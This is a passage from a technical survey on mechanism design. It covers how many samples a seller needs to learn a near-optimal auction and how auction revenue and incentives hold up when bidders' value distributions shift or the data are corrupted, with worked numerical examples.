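When the number of bidders, n, is large, the winner's value is usually in roughly the highest 1/n of that bidder's own distribution. Far fewer than n samples from a bidder's distribution will probably include none from that range. In Cole and Roughgarden's hardest example, all bidders have the same heavy-tailed distribution except that each has a different, unknown maximum. A bidder whose value is at their maximum has a virtual value equal to that value, while a bidder anywhere below their maximum has a virtual value of −1. Suppose two bidders both report values higher than any in their samples, and only one of them is at their maximum. The optimal auction sells to that bidder, but the seller cannot tell which one it is.

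This matters only to a seller who wants nearly all of the optimal revenue. A seller can get a quarter of it with just one sample from each bidder.

### Limiting the choice of auctions

One way to prove that a learned auction will perform well is to restrict the seller to a class of auctions. If every auction in the class earns about as much on the samples as it would on new bidders, the one that earns the most on the samples must be close to the best in the class. The class must be small enough for this to hold but large enough to contain a good auction for any prior.

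Morgenstern and Roughgarden (2015), in *The Pseudo-Dimension of Near-Optimal Auctions*, proposed *t-level auctions* for learning from samples. Each bidder has t thresholds, and a bidder's level is the number of thresholds their value reaches. The bidder with the highest level wins, provided they reach at least their first threshold, and ties are broken in a fixed order. The winner pays the lowest of their own thresholds at which they would still have won. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy whatever the thresholds are, so badly learned thresholds can reduce revenue but don't give bidders a reason to misreport their values.

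Suppose again that A's value is uniform between 0 and 100 and B's is uniform between 0 and 200. A's thresholds are 50 and 75 and B's are 100 and 125, which correspond to virtual values of 0 and 50, and B wins ties. If A reports 80 and B reports 110, A has reached two thresholds and B only one, so A wins and pays 75. This auction earns 64.1 on average, compared with 64.6 for the optimal auction. With only the first threshold for each bidder, it would still earn 62.5 on average.

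The *pseudo-dimension* measures how flexible such a class is. Take a list of samples, each containing one value per bidder, and set a revenue target for each sample. If the class contains an auction for every possible pattern of met and missed targets, a good fit to that list is no evidence of good performance on new bidders. The pseudo-dimension is the length of the longest list for which targets can be chosen so that this happens.

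The pseudo-dimension of t-level auctions with n bidders is at most on the order of nt log(nt). The proof counts the patterns these auctions can produce on a list of m samples. Who wins depends only on how the nt thresholds are ordered among the recorded values, and the number of distinct patterns is at most (nm + nt)^(3nt). For fixed n and t, this bound grows as a power of m, while fitting every pattern would take 2^m different auctions. These auctions therefore cannot fit every pattern once m is well above nt.

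With more levels, the best auction in the class comes closer to the true optimum but takes more data to learn. If values lie between 1 and H, on the order of (1 + log H)/ε levels are enough to come within ε of the best revenue. Morgenstern and Roughgarden's bound is then about nH²/ε³ samples, again ignoring logarithmic factors. They did not give an efficient way to find the best thresholds.

Guo, Huang and Zhang explain why arguments of this kind do no better than 1/ε³. The number of auctions the seller must consider seems to grow exponentially in n/ε. The number of samples required is roughly 1/ε² times the logarithm of that number, or n/ε³.

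### Estimating the distribution cautiously

Their own method leaves the seller free to choose any auction but makes the estimated distribution deliberately pessimistic. For each recorded value, the seller takes the fraction q of samples at or above it and replaces q with

q − √(2q(1 − q)L/m) − 4L/m

or with zero if this is negative. Here m is the number of samples per bidder, L is ln(2mn/δ) and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The seller then runs Myerson's auction, with ironing if necessary, as if this lower estimate were the truth.

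The correction replaces a separate guard against rare high values. Suppose the seller has 1,000 samples from one buyer, of which 900 are 1 and 100 are 20, and accepts a 5 percent chance of failure. The formula lowers the fraction willing to pay 20 from 0.1 to about 0.014, so that price seems to earn 0.28 and the seller charges 1. With 10,000 samples in the same proportions, the fraction falls only to 0.08 and the price of 20 seems to earn 1.59, so the seller charges 20. The caution costs the seller revenue with 1,000 samples, because the evidence for charging 20 is already strong but the formula's margins are wide enough to cover every value and every prior at once.

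The proof relies on a property that Devanur, Huang and Psomas established in 2016. If values tend to be higher than the seller assumed, Myerson's auction for the assumed distribution earns at least as much as the seller expected. This is easy to see with one buyer, who is more likely than expected to accept any given price. It is less obvious with several bidders, because the auction also compares their virtual values.

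The learned auction therefore earns at least the pessimistic estimate, but we still have to show that this estimate is not too low. Guo, Huang and Zhang reduce the true distribution by about twice the statistical error and show that the learned auction earns at least the optimal revenue for this reduced distribution. Telling the true and reduced distributions apart would take about m/n samples. But when values lie between 0 and 1, about 1/ε² samples are enough to estimate an auction's average revenue to within ε. If the optimal auction earned noticeably different amounts under the two distributions, estimating its revenue would tell them apart. So once m/n is well above 1/ε², the two amounts must be nearly equal.

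The same method achieves the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, for each standard class, even if the seller doesn't know which class applies. The table compares these rates with the number of samples needed to learn a single reserve price for all bidders. Jin, Lu and Xiao (2019) derived that number in *Learning Reserve Prices in Second-Price Auctions* for bidders whose values follow different distributions.

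| Bidders' distributions | Optimal auction | Best common reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | n/ε³ | 1/ε³ |
| Monotone hazard rate | n/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Values between 1 and H | nH/ε² | H/ε² |
| Values between 0 and 1, with loss ε measured in money | n/ε² | 1/ε² |

With ten bidders and ε = 0.1, the formulas for the optimal auction give 10,000 samples per bidder for regular priors and 1,000 for a monotone hazard rate. Halving ε multiplies the first figure by eight and the second by four. The hazard-rate row is exact only if it includes discrete distributions. For continuous ones, the best known lower bounds have ε^1.5 in place of ε², which leaves a gap between the upper and lower bounds. *Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids* (2026) confirms that this gap was still open for a common reserve in November 2026. Huang and colleagues had closed it by 2018 for a single buyer with a continuous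 distribution, showing that the rate is 1/ε^1.5, up to logarithmic factors.

A common reserve takes less data to learn because only the two highest values affect the outcome. The seller can learn the distribution of those two numbers without knowing whose they are, so the amount of data needed does not grow with the number of bidders. Jin, Lu and Xiao's result holds for any correlation between bidders' values, as long as the values have a known upper limit.

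Learning a common reserve takes fewer samples, but the target is only the revenue of the best common reserve, not that of the optimal auction. For bidders A and B, the target is 55.7 instead of 64.6. Feng and Jin report that when priors are regular, the best common reserve always earns at least 38 percent of the optimal revenue, but no more than 46 percent in the worst cases. A seller with little data may still earn more by learning a common reserve accurately than by learning a separate handicap for each bidder badly.

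A simple auction does not always require less data. A seller could approach n bidders one at a time and offer each a fixed price. *Sample Complexity of Posted Pricing for a Single Item* (2024) shows that learning prices that come within ε of the most revenue such prices can earn takes about n/ε² samples when bidders' distributions differ. If the goal is welfare, about 1/ε² samples are enough, however many bidders there are.

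### Several items

Neither of these proofs extends easily to several items. The first requires a manageable class of auctions that always contains a nearly optimal one, and nobody knows what optimal multi-item auctions look like in general. The second requires revenue to rise when values do, which isn't always true with several items.

Gonczarowski and Weinberg (2018), in *The Sample Complexity of Up-to-ε Multi-Dimensional Revenue Maximization*, showed how to avoid both problems when each bidder's values for the different items are independent. The seller rounds the recorded values down to multiples of ε and estimates a separate distribution for each bidder and item. The seller then finds the best auction for those estimates and runs it on new bids, rounded in the same way. The number of samples needed is polynomial in the number of bidders, the number of items, the maximum value H and 1/ε.

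The proof counts how many different auctions the method could produce, and does not use the form of the auctions. With S samples, each rounded value can have one of only S + 1 frequencies. For n bidders and k items, there are therefore at most about (S + 1)^(nkH/ε) possible sets of estimates, and no more auctions than that. This number grows as a power of S, while the chance that the samples misrepresent a given auction's revenue falls exponentially in S. With enough samples, the seller can therefore trust the revenue figures for all of the auctions at once.

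The resulting auction is only approximately BIC, so a bidder may gain a little on average by lying, but an honest bidder never expects to lose from taking part, whatever the others report. An auction that is exactly BIC for the estimated distribution need not be exactly BIC for the true one, as Yao's example with two items shows. A method exists to remove the remaining incentive to lie, but with several bidders it needs a number of samples exponential in the number of items. Gonczarowski and Weinberg left open whether a polynomial number is enough. They obtain exact incentive compatibility when there is a single bidder or a single item.

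Their result also assumes unlimited computing power, because the seller has to find the best multi-item auction for the estimated distribution, and no one knows an efficient way to do that in general. The seller would face this difficulty even if they knew the prior.

The counting argument depends on a bidder's values for different items being independent. With ten items and ten possible values for each, the seller has to estimate 100 frequencies per bidder if the values are independent, but one for each of ten billion combinations if they can depend on one another in any way.

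Dughmi, Han and Nisan (2018), in *Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization*, proved that this difficulty is real for one buyer who wants only one of k items and values each between 1 and H. For some distributions with dependent values, any auction with a description shorter than 2^(k/400) bits earns at most a fraction of order 1/log H of the best revenue. This also limits what a seller can learn from samples. The samples and the learning method together describe the learned auction, so a short list of samples can produce only auctions with short descriptions. The theorem matters mainly for how the requirement grows, since 2^(k/400) is only about 1,000 even with 4,000 items.

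The same paper gives an example of *overfitting*, in which an auction fits the samples so closely that it fails on new buyers. Suppose there are 1,000 items, and the buyer values each one at 1 with probability 0.1, at 2 with probability 0.0001 and at 0 otherwise. Almost every buyer values some item at 1 or more, so pricing every item at 1 earns almost 1.

A seller can earn more from the recorded buyers by charging 2 for every item and adding one special offer for each recorded buyer. Each offer lets a buyer pay 1 for a random item from the set that one recorded buyer valued at exactly 1. A recorded buyer who values no item at 2 accepts the offer based on their own values and pays 1. A recorded buyer who does value an item at 2 has nothing to gain from the offers and pays 2 for their favorite item. A new buyer values only about a tenth of the items in any offer, so each offer is worth about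 0.1 to them and they reject them all. The seller then earns only about 0.19 on average per new buyer, from the few who value an item at 2.

The overfitting in this example comes from treating the recorded combinations of values as the only possible ones. Because the item values are independent, Gonczarowski and Weinberg can avoid this by estimating the distribution of each item's value separately. Dughmi and colleagues' remedy, which does not require independence, is to consider only auctions with short descriptions. A number of samples polynomial in the permitted length is then enough to find one that earns nearly as much as the best of them. But when values are dependent, even the best of these auctions may earn far less than the optimal auction.

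### What the guarantees assume

The bounds count samples in an idealized sense, and a long record of past auctions may not meet the conditions:

- The samples are true values. Shaded bids understate values, and real records may be censored, meaning that some bids are missing or only partly visible.
- The draws are independent. If 100 buyers each appear ten times with the same value, the seller has 1,000 records but the information of only 100 samples.
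- The distribution does not shift. If it does, a longer record only describes the old market more precisely.
- Bidders do not respond strategically to the learning itself. *Auctions with Price Predictions* (2026) notes that current bidders cannot influence a price learned from an independent past sample. The same is not true of a bidder who returns, and who may bid low today to face a lower reserve tomorrow.

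In a DSIC auction for one item, errors in the first three conditions cost only revenue. In an approximately BIC auction for several items, the same errors can also increase a bidder's gain from lying. Strategic responses are a problem even in DSIC auctions, because a bidder who looks ahead to later auctions may do better by lying in this one.

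## Theory: what survives when the distribution changes

When the distribution of values shifts, an auction may earn less than one designed for the new distribution would, and bidders may no longer do best by reporting their values honestly. A DSIC auction can have only the first problem, while an auction that is BIC but not DSIC can have both.

### An outdated reserve price

In the earlier example, two bidders with values uniform on [0,1] compete in a second-price auction with the optimal reserve of 0.5. If their values become uniform on [0,b], the best reserve becomes b/2, which earns 5b/12 on average. If the seller keeps the old reserve, the auction earns b/3 + 1/(4b) − 1/(6b²) on average for any b of at least 0.5.

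| Upper limit b | Old reserve of 0.5 | No reserve | Best reserve, b/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.208 |
| 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| 0.8 | 0.319 | 0.267 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.833 |

If values fall by a fifth, the old reserve still earns 96 percent of the new optimum. If they fall by more than a third, the seller would do better with no reserve, and if they fall by half, nobody is willing to pay the old reserve and the seller earns nothing. A rise in values is less dangerous. However far values rise, the old reserve earns at least 80 percent of the new optimum, because even an auction without a reserve earns that much.

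Honest bidding remains a dominant strategy in every row of the table. In *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms*, Bachrach, Chen and colleagues (2026) say the attraction of such auctions is that the seller can predict how bidders will bid without assuming anything about their beliefs.

It also helps the seller recover from the shift. If bidders don't look ahead to later auctions, their bids now stop at 0.8, and the seller can see that the reserve should be 0.4. But if values fall so far that nobody can meet the reserve, bidders may not bid at all, and the seller learns only that values are below 0.5.

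### Incentives depend on what bidders believe

Under a different payment rule, the higher report still wins, but the winner pays half their own report and there is no reserve. If the rival reports honestly and has a value uniform on [0,1], a report of z wins with probability z and gives a bidder with value v an average gain of z(v − z/2). This is highest at z = v, so the auction is BIC for two bidders with uniform values.

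Suppose the rival's distribution becomes F(x) = x², which makes high values more common. A report of z now wins with probability z², and the average gain is z²(v − z/2). A bidder with value v does best by reporting 4v/3 if v is at most 3/4, and by reporting 1 if v is higher. A bidder with value 0.6 who reports honestly wins 36 percent of the time, pays 0.3 when it wins, and gains 0.108 on average. If it reports 0.8 instead, it wins 64 percent of the time, pays 0.4 when it wins, and gains 0.128 on average. For every value up to 3/4, a bidder gains about 18.5 percent more by reporting 4v/3 than by reporting honestly.

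If the rival becomes weaker instead, with F(x) = √x, the best report is 2v/3. The payment rule shades every report by the amount that is optimal against a rival whose value is uniformly distributed, so bidders who expect a different distribution misreport to correct for this.

Whether a bidder reports honestly depends on what the bidder believes about the rival's values, not on their true distribution. If the rival's values shift and the bidder doesn't notice, the bidder keeps reporting honestly and misses the extra gain. If the bidder wrongly thinks the rival has become stronger, the bidder exaggerates even though the seller's prior is still correct. A seller therefore cannot establish that reports are honest by checking the prior against data, because the data do not show what bidders believe about one another. *Scale-robust Auctions* (2025) mentions robustness to bidders' beliefs as a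 benefit of keeping to incentive-compatible auctions when the prior is unknown.

Misreporting can raise or lower the seller's revenue. Suppose the distribution of both bidders' values changes to F(x) = x² and the rules allow reports above 1. If both bidders still report honestly, the seller earns 0.4. If both know about the change and adapt to it, each reports 4/3 of their value in equilibrium, and the seller earns 0.533. If the distribution instead changes to F(x) = √x, the bidders' adaptation lowers revenue from 0.25 to 0.167.

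In both cases, the seller can no longer take bidders' reports as their true values. Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* that this is a problem for a seller who is still learning. Second-price auctions stay truthful while the seller tries out inaccurate reserve prices, but in general a badly chosen mechanism encourages bidders to lie, and their lies corrupt the data the seller uses to choose the next mechanism.

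### How to measure a shift

A theorem about small shifts has to define "small". Four distances between distributions are commonly used for this, and three of them are easiest to understand through *coupling*, which means drawing values in pairs, one from each distribution, and matching the two values in each pair as closely as possible.

- *Total variation distance* is the lowest probability, over all couplings, that the two values in a pair differ at all. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.
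- *Kolmogorov distance* is the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions. It therefore considers only events of the form "the value is at most x".
- *Prokhorov distance* is the smallest ε for which some coupling keeps the two values within ε of each other, except with probability ε or less.
- *Wasserstein distance* is the average distance between the two values under the best coupling. It is also called the earth mover's distance, because it is the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.

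| Change in values | Total variation | Kolmogorov | Prokhorov | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0,1] becomes uniform on [0,0.8] | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Uniform on [0,1], rounded down to whole hundredths | 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| All values fall from 1.01 to 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| All values are 1, then one in a hundred rises to 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

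Rounding produces the largest possible total variation distance, because almost no value stays unchanged. Kolmogorov distance stays small under rounding when values are spread out, but not when rounding moves them all across the same point. Prokhorov distance stays small even if every value changes slightly and a few change a lot. Only Wasserstein distance reflects how far those few values have moved.

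A revenue guarantee covers more cases when it uses a distance that is small for more kinds of shift, but such guarantees are harder to obtain because a small distance can still allow a large loss of revenue. In the third row, the Prokhorov and Wasserstein distances are only 0.02, yet a seller who charges 1 goes from always selling to never selling.

### Why a small change in total variation does limited harm

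Suppose the joint distribution of all the bidders' values shifts by δ in total variation. We can couple the old and new values so that they are identical except with probability δ. If everyone reports honestly and revenue always lies between 0 and V, the auction's average revenue can change by at most δV.

*On the Robustness of Mechanism Design under Total Variation Distance* (Makur, Mertzanidis and colleagues, 2023) applies this argument twice to compare the optimal DSIC auction for the old distribution with the best one for the new distribution. The old auction earns at most δV less under the new distribution than under the old one. The new auction likewise earns at most δV less under the old distribution than under the new one. Since the old auction is optimal under the old distribution, it earns at least as much there as the new auction does. After the shift, the old auction is therefore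 within 2δV of the new optimum.

This bound covers the worst shift of a given size and is often very loose. When two bidders' values shrink from [0,1] to [0,0.8], the joint distribution shifts by 0.36, so the bound allows a loss of 0.72, but keeping the old reserve loses only about 0.015.

A similar argument limits what a bidder can gain by lying in a BIC auction. Suppose there is one item, values are independent and lie between 0 and H, payments are never negative and honest bidders never pay more than their value. For a bidder with a given value and report, the gain then varies by at most H as the rivals' reports change. If the joint distribution of the rivals' values shifts by δ, the average gain from that report changes by at most δH. The shift can therefore make honesty worse by at most δH and a lie better by at most δH. Since no lie did better than honesty on average before the shift,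 a lie can now be ahead by at most 2δH. An auction is called *ε-BIC* if no lie does better than honesty by more than ε on average.

In the example with F(x) = x², the rival's distribution has shifted by 0.25, so the limit is 0.5. The most any bidder gains by lying is about 0.044.

Makur and colleagues give an example in which the gain from lying equals the shift. Two bidders each have a value of 1 or 2 with equal probability. If the first bidder reports 2, that bidder wins and pays 1.5. If both report 1, the first bidder wins and pays 1. Otherwise, the second bidder wins and pays 2. A first bidder with value 2 gains 0.5 by being honest. Reporting 1 instead yields a gain of 1 with probability 0.5, which is also 0.5 on average, so the auction is BIC. If the second bidder becomes more likely to have value 1 by ε, lying gains 0.5 + ε on average, which is ε more than honesty. An arbitrarily small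 shift can therefore stop a BIC auction from being exactly truthful, but the gain from lying grows only in proportion to the shift.

### Preparing an auction for a range of distributions

A seller who knows roughly how large a shift to expect can adjust the auction in advance. Brustle and colleagues look for a single auction that does well under every distribution close to the assumed one. They assume that values are independent across bidders and lie between 0 and H.

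When a seller has one item and each of n bidders' distributions shifts by up to ε in Kolmogorov distance, the Myerson auction designed for the old distributions still earns within an amount of order nHε of the new optimum. This is because its revenue depends on the probabilities that values fall in certain intervals, and the shift changes each of these probabilities by at most 2ε.

It can fail under a shift in *Lévy distance*, a one-dimensional relative of Prokhorov distance that also counts a small fall in every value as a small shift. To repair it, the seller assumes the worst case by subtracting ε from every value and moving the highest ε of probability to the bottom, then runs Myerson's auction for the resulting distribution. True values are always at least as high as under this distribution, so by the property that Devanur, Huang and Psomas proved, the auction earns at least what the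 seller expects. The loss is again of order nHε, and the repaired auction is DSIC.

For two bidders with uniform values and ε = 0.1, the repair lowers the reserve from 0.5 to 0.4. This costs 2 percent of revenue if the distribution stays the same, but 0.4 is the optimal reserve if values shrink to [0, 0.8]. In the worst case within the allowed range, the seller earns 0.277 with the new reserve, compared with 0.264 with the old one.

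With several items, higher values can reduce the best possible revenue, so assuming lower values is not safe. Brustle and colleagues use the coupling argument instead. Their repaired auction replaces any report that the assumed distribution rules out with the permitted report that suits the bidder best, then runs the original auction. Let ρ be the sum of the total variation shifts across bidders. If each bidder's value for a set of items is the sum of their values for the individual items, the repaired version of a BIC auction for m items is ε-BIC with ε = 2mHρ, and its revenue under honest reporting falls by at most nmHρ. Honest bidders still never lose by taking part.

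Yao's auction for two bidders and two items, where each value is 1 or 2, illustrates these bounds. If each bidder's distribution shifts by 0.01, then by the theorem a bidder can gain at most 0.16 by lying, and revenue can fall by at most 0.16, or 5 percent. One shift of this size makes a rival with values (1,2) one percentage point more likely and a rival with values (2,1) one point less likely. Under that shift, a bidder with values (2,2) gains only 0.005 by claiming to have values (1,2).

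With a single bidder there are no rivals to be wrong about, and the repaired auction is exactly truthful even with several items.

Prokhorov shifts need one more step, because values that have moved very slightly count as completely different in total variation. Rounding values to a fixed grid would make most of them equal again, unless many lie close to a grid line and end up on different sides of it. Brustle and colleagues place the grid at random, so two values 0.0001 apart on a grid of width 0.01 have a 1 percent chance of being separated. After rounding, the two distributions are close in total variation on average, and the earlier argument applies. The loss and the gain from lying now shrink more slowly as the shift gets smaller, in proportion to its square root or worse.

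These results also let a seller estimate the distribution by any method, then design an auction for the estimate and treat the estimation error as a shift. This makes learning possible when a bidder's values for different items depend on one another, a case that Gonczarowski and Weinberg's result excluded. Arbitrary dependence still requires exponentially many samples. But if each value interacts directly with only a few others, as in statistical models such as Markov random fields and Bayesian networks, the number needed is polynomial in the number of items and exponential only in the number of values that interact directly.

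### Corrupted samples

An additive bound such as nHε is of little use when values have no clear upper limit. If a few buyers might pay 1,000 but the best auction earns 5, an allowed loss of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 exceeds the best auction's entire revenue, so the bound guarantees nothing. In *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, Hartline (2026) argues that a guarantee meant to hold at every scale should be a fraction of the optimal revenue. The largest possible additive loss grows without limit as values grow, while a fraction does not depend on the units.

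In *Robust Learning of Optimal Auctions*, Guo, Jordan and Zampetakis (2021) prove guarantees of this form for one item and several independent bidders, with no upper limit on values. The seller's samples come from distributions within Kolmogorov distance α of the true ones. This includes cases where someone has tampered with a fraction α of the data.

Such tampering can cost a seller nearly all their revenue if they choose the price that earns the most on the recorded data. Suppose a buyer's value is exponential with mean 1, so that a fraction e^(−p) of buyers would pay a price of p. The best price is 1, which earns 0.368 on average. Now someone replaces the lowest 5 percent of the recorded values with 10. A price of 10 then seems to earn 0.5, more than any other price, but it actually earns about 0.0005. More data does not help if 5 percent of it is always corrupt.

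In this example, the true distribution has a monotone hazard rate, and a seller who knows this can tell that the data are corrupted. The data show buyers dropping out quickly at low prices but hardly at all between 5 and 10, which a monotone hazard rate rules out.

Guo, Jordan and Zampetakis consider every distribution that has the assumed shape and lies within α of the data. They take the one with the lowest values and run Myerson's auction for it. In the example, this recovers the original exponential curve for all values up to 10, and the seller charges 1.

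With a monotone hazard rate, this method earns 1 − O(α) of the optimal revenue from a single buyer, so it loses at most a constant times α of that revenue. With a regular distribution, it earns 1 − O(√α). The bounds differ because of how likely the buyer is to pay the best price. Under a monotone hazard rate, that probability is at least 37 percent, so misestimating it by α produces a relative error of at most 2.7α.

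Under a regular distribution, the proportion of buyers who would pay the best price may be tiny, and an error of α could reduce it to zero. In that case, the seller can choose a lower price that a fraction √α of buyers would pay. Regularity ensures that this price earns at least 1 − √α of the best revenue, and an error of α in a proportion of √α is a relative error of √α.

With several bidders, the sum of their corruption levels replaces α, and a logarithmic factor appears in the hazard-rate case. Lower bounds show that no DSIC auction can improve on either rate by more than logarithmic factors. For regular distributions, the theorem guarantees at least 1 − 5√α of the optimum when the seller knows the corrupted distribution exactly, which is 95 percent at α = 0.0001 and 50 percent at α = 0.01. When the seller has only samples, about 1/α² from each bidder are enough to achieve the same rates,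 up to logarithmic factors.

### Discounting prices

A seller can guard against a slight fall in values by lowering the price slightly. Suppose one buyer's value lies between 0 and 1 and its distribution shifts by ε in Wasserstein distance. If the seller cuts the price by t, a buyer who would have paid the old price rejects the new one only if their value has fallen by more than t. Since values move by ε on average, at most a fraction ε/t of buyers can have values that fell that far. The seller therefore loses at most t from the lower price and ε/t from lost sales. A cut of √ε makes these two bounds equal and limits the total loss to 2√ε. With ε = 0.0001, the seller cuts the price by 0.01 and loses at most 0.02.

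Hart and Nisan (2025), in *The Root of Revenue Continuity*, extended this to one buyer and any number of items. The buyer's values for the items may depend on one another in any way and need not have an upper limit. If X and Y are two distributions of the buyer's values, Rev is the best possible revenue and W is the Wasserstein distance between them, then

|√Rev(X) − √Rev(Y)| ≤ √W(X,Y)

If the best revenue is 1 before a shift of 0.01 in Wasserstein distance, it is between 0.81 and 1.21 afterwards. The square roots in the bound are necessary. Suppose every buyer has a value of 1, and then a tenth of the buyers' values drop to 0.9. The distance is only 0.01, but the best revenue falls by 0.1, because the seller must either charge everyone 0.9 or lose a tenth of the sales.

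The same paper shows that the seller can earn nearly this much without knowing Y, by reducing every price in the old mechanism by the same percentage. The proof compares a buyer's choices before and after the shift. Let x be the old values and y the new ones. The buyer used to choose an option that provides the items with probabilities q at a price of s. After a discount of η, the buyer chooses an option with probabilities q′ and an old price of s′. Each choice was the best available at the time, so

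q·x − s ≥ q′·x − s′

q′·y − (1 − η)s′ ≥ q·y − (1 − η)s

Adding these gives η(s − s′) ≤ (q − q′)·(x − y). The right-hand side is at most |x − y|, the total change in the buyer's values, because probabilities differ by at most 1. The buyer therefore switches to an option whose old price is lower by at most |x − y|/η. If the old mechanism earned R, the discounted one earns at least (1 − η)(R − W/η) on average.

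A percentage discount reduces high prices by more than low ones, which makes expensive options relatively more attractive and discourages buyers from trading down. If revenue is at most M, a discount of η = ε/(2M) limits the loss to ε, provided the Wasserstein shift is no larger than ε²/(4M). With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the seller takes 5 percent off every price and can tolerate a shift of up to 0.0025. The loss is at most 0.2 compared with the new optimum, which may be higher than the old one. A much smaller discount would not work, because too many buyers would still trade down or leave.

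Hart and Nisan contrast this with an earlier result by Sergiu Hart and Philip Reny, which uses Prokhorov distance and requires bounded values. If one buyer in a thousand has a value of 1,000 and the rest have 0, the seller can earn 1 on average. If that one buyer's value also drops to 0, the seller earns nothing, although the Prokhorov distance between the two distributions is only 0.001. The Wasserstein distance is 1, which reflects the size of the loss.

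The discount also protects against overfitting, but only if the samples are close to the true distribution in Wasserstein distance. In Dughmi, Han and Nisan's example with 1,000 items, a new buyer usually differs from every recorded buyer on well over a hundred items. This makes the distance so large that the theorem gives no guarantee, and the special offers fail as before.

An unnecessary discount loses revenue. *Safety-Performance Frontiers in Data-Driven Monopoly Pricing* (Feng, 2026) examines this loss for a seller with one item, one buyer and a long record of past customers. The past customers' values may come from different distributions, as long as each is within ε of the future buyer's distribution. If ε is measured in Kolmogorov distance and values lie between 0 and 1, the seller can simply charge the price that would have earned the most on the record. Such a shift changes the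 revenue from any price by at most ε. At worst, the record overstates the revenue from the chosen price by ε and understates the revenue from the best price by ε, so the seller loses at most 2ε.

Under a Wasserstein shift, the same method can fail completely. *Beyond IID* (2022) gives an example in which all past buyers have the same value and future buyers have a very slightly lower one, so the seller never makes a sale.

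Feng shows how the two kinds of protection conflict. Suppose 60 percent of past buyers had a value of 1 and 40 percent had a value of 0.5. In the future, either nothing changes or the values of a third of the high-value buyers (20 percent of all buyers) drop to 0.95. The second case is a Wasserstein shift of only 0.01.

| Price | Revenue if nothing changes | Revenue if 20 percent drop to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
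| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Cutting the price to 0.95 saves 0.17 in the second future but costs 0.03 in the first. That 0.03 is more than the 0.02 the seller could lose by charging the historically best price under a Kolmogorov shift of 0.01. The seller sees the same data in both cases, so no amount of data helps to choose between the two prices.

Feng proves that this conflict applies to every pricing method, including those that set prices at random. Suppose, for example, that no interval of length u contains the values of more than a fraction 5√u of future buyers, and let ε = 0.0001. Ignoring constant factors, a seller who limits the loss under Kolmogorov shifts to 0.0002 may lose about 0.046 under Wasserstein shifts. Raising the Kolmogorov limit to 0.005 reduces the Wasserstein loss to about 0.02, and raising it to 0.01 reduces the Wasserstein loss to 0.01, the lowest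 rate possible.

The seller must also decide how large a shift to prepare for. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Ball and Kattwinkel (2024) on auctions that are robust within a chosen set of distributions but fail just outside it. For instance, a seller who expects a value of 1.01 to fall to no less than 0.99 could charge 0.99. If the value falls to 0.989, the seller earns nothing. Ball and Kattwinkel therefore require a guarantee to remain stable when the set is slightly wrong.

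### Several bidders and dependent values

These theorems differ in how many bidders they cover and which values may depend on one another:

| Result | Bidders | Items | Dependence allowed | Honesty after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brustle and colleagues, one item | Several | One | None | Dominant strategy |
| Brustle and colleagues, several items | Several | Several | Among one bidder's values | Nearly optimal on average |
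| Makur and colleagues, DSIC auctions | Several | Several | Any | Dominant strategy |
| Makur and colleagues, BIC auctions | Several | Several | Any | Nearly optimal on average, for most types |
| Guo, Jordan and Zampetakis | Several | One | None | Dominant strategy |
| Hart and Nisan | One | Several | Among the buyer's values | Optimal |
| Feng | One | One | Does not arise | Optimal |

The words "for most types" matter when bidders' values are correlated, because a bidder's own value is then evidence about the rivals' values. Suppose a bidder has a value of 10 with probability 0.01. A shift of 0.01 in the joint distribution can completely change what a bidder with that value should expect of the others. Makur and colleagues therefore limit the gain from lying for all but a fraction q of a bidder's possible types. If payments and values are at most H, those types gain at most 8Hδ/q on average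 by lying. With H = 1, δ = 0.0001 and q = 0.02, at least 98 percent of types can gain no more than 0.04 on average. The theorem also assumes that honest bidders never lose money in any individual case. This assumption rules out Crémer and McLean's fees, which can drive bidders away after a small error in the prior.

A seller who checks only the correlation between each pair of bidders' values can also miss strong dependence among them. Suppose three bidders each have a value of 1 or 2 with equal probability. If their values are independent, a second-price auction earns 1.5 on average. If the number of bidders with value 2 is always odd, and the four possible combinations are equally likely, the auction earns only 1.25. If the number is always even, again with four equally likely combinations, it earns 1.75. In both of these cases any two bidders' values are still independent, so every pairwise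 correlation is zero.

Bidders' values are *pairwise independent* if every two of them are independent, even if all of them together are not. In *On Robustness to k-wise Independence of Optimal Bayesian Mechanisms*, Gravin and Wang (2024) studied a seller who knows each bidder's distribution exactly but wrongly assumes that all the values are independent. When bidders have different distributions and their values are only pairwise independent, Myerson's auction can lose almost all its revenue. In an example with n bidders, it earns only a fraction of order 1/n of what it would earn if all the values were independent. If every three bidders' values are independent, it always earns at least a constant fraction of that revenue, however many bidders there are.

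A second-price auction with a common reserve earns at least a constant fraction of the optimal revenue when bidders' values are only pairwise independent, provided each bidder's distribution is regular. If the bidders also share the same distribution and the seller uses Myerson's reserve, the fraction is at least 1/2.63, or 38 percent. This guarantee is weak, but the seller can check the independence it requires by comparing bidders two at a time. Myerson's individual handicaps earn more when values are fully independent, but they expose the seller to dependence among three or more bidders, which pairwise checks cannot detect.

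## Theory: auctions that rely less on the prior

The designs in the last section start from an assumed or estimated distribution and allow for some error in it. A seller can instead choose rules that use little or no information about the distribution, and accept lower revenue when the usual estimate would have been right. The size of this loss depends mostly on the number of bidders.

### An extra bidder instead of a reserve

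In 1996, Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer compared setting the best reserve price with attracting one more bidder. If values are uniform on [0,1], a second-price auction with two bidders and the best reserve earns 0.417 on average. With three bidders and no reserve, it earns 0.5, the average of the second-highest of three values. Bulow and Klemperer proved that if bidders' values are independent draws from one regular distribution, a second-price auction with n + 1 bidders and no reserve earns at least as much on average as the optimal auction with n bidders.

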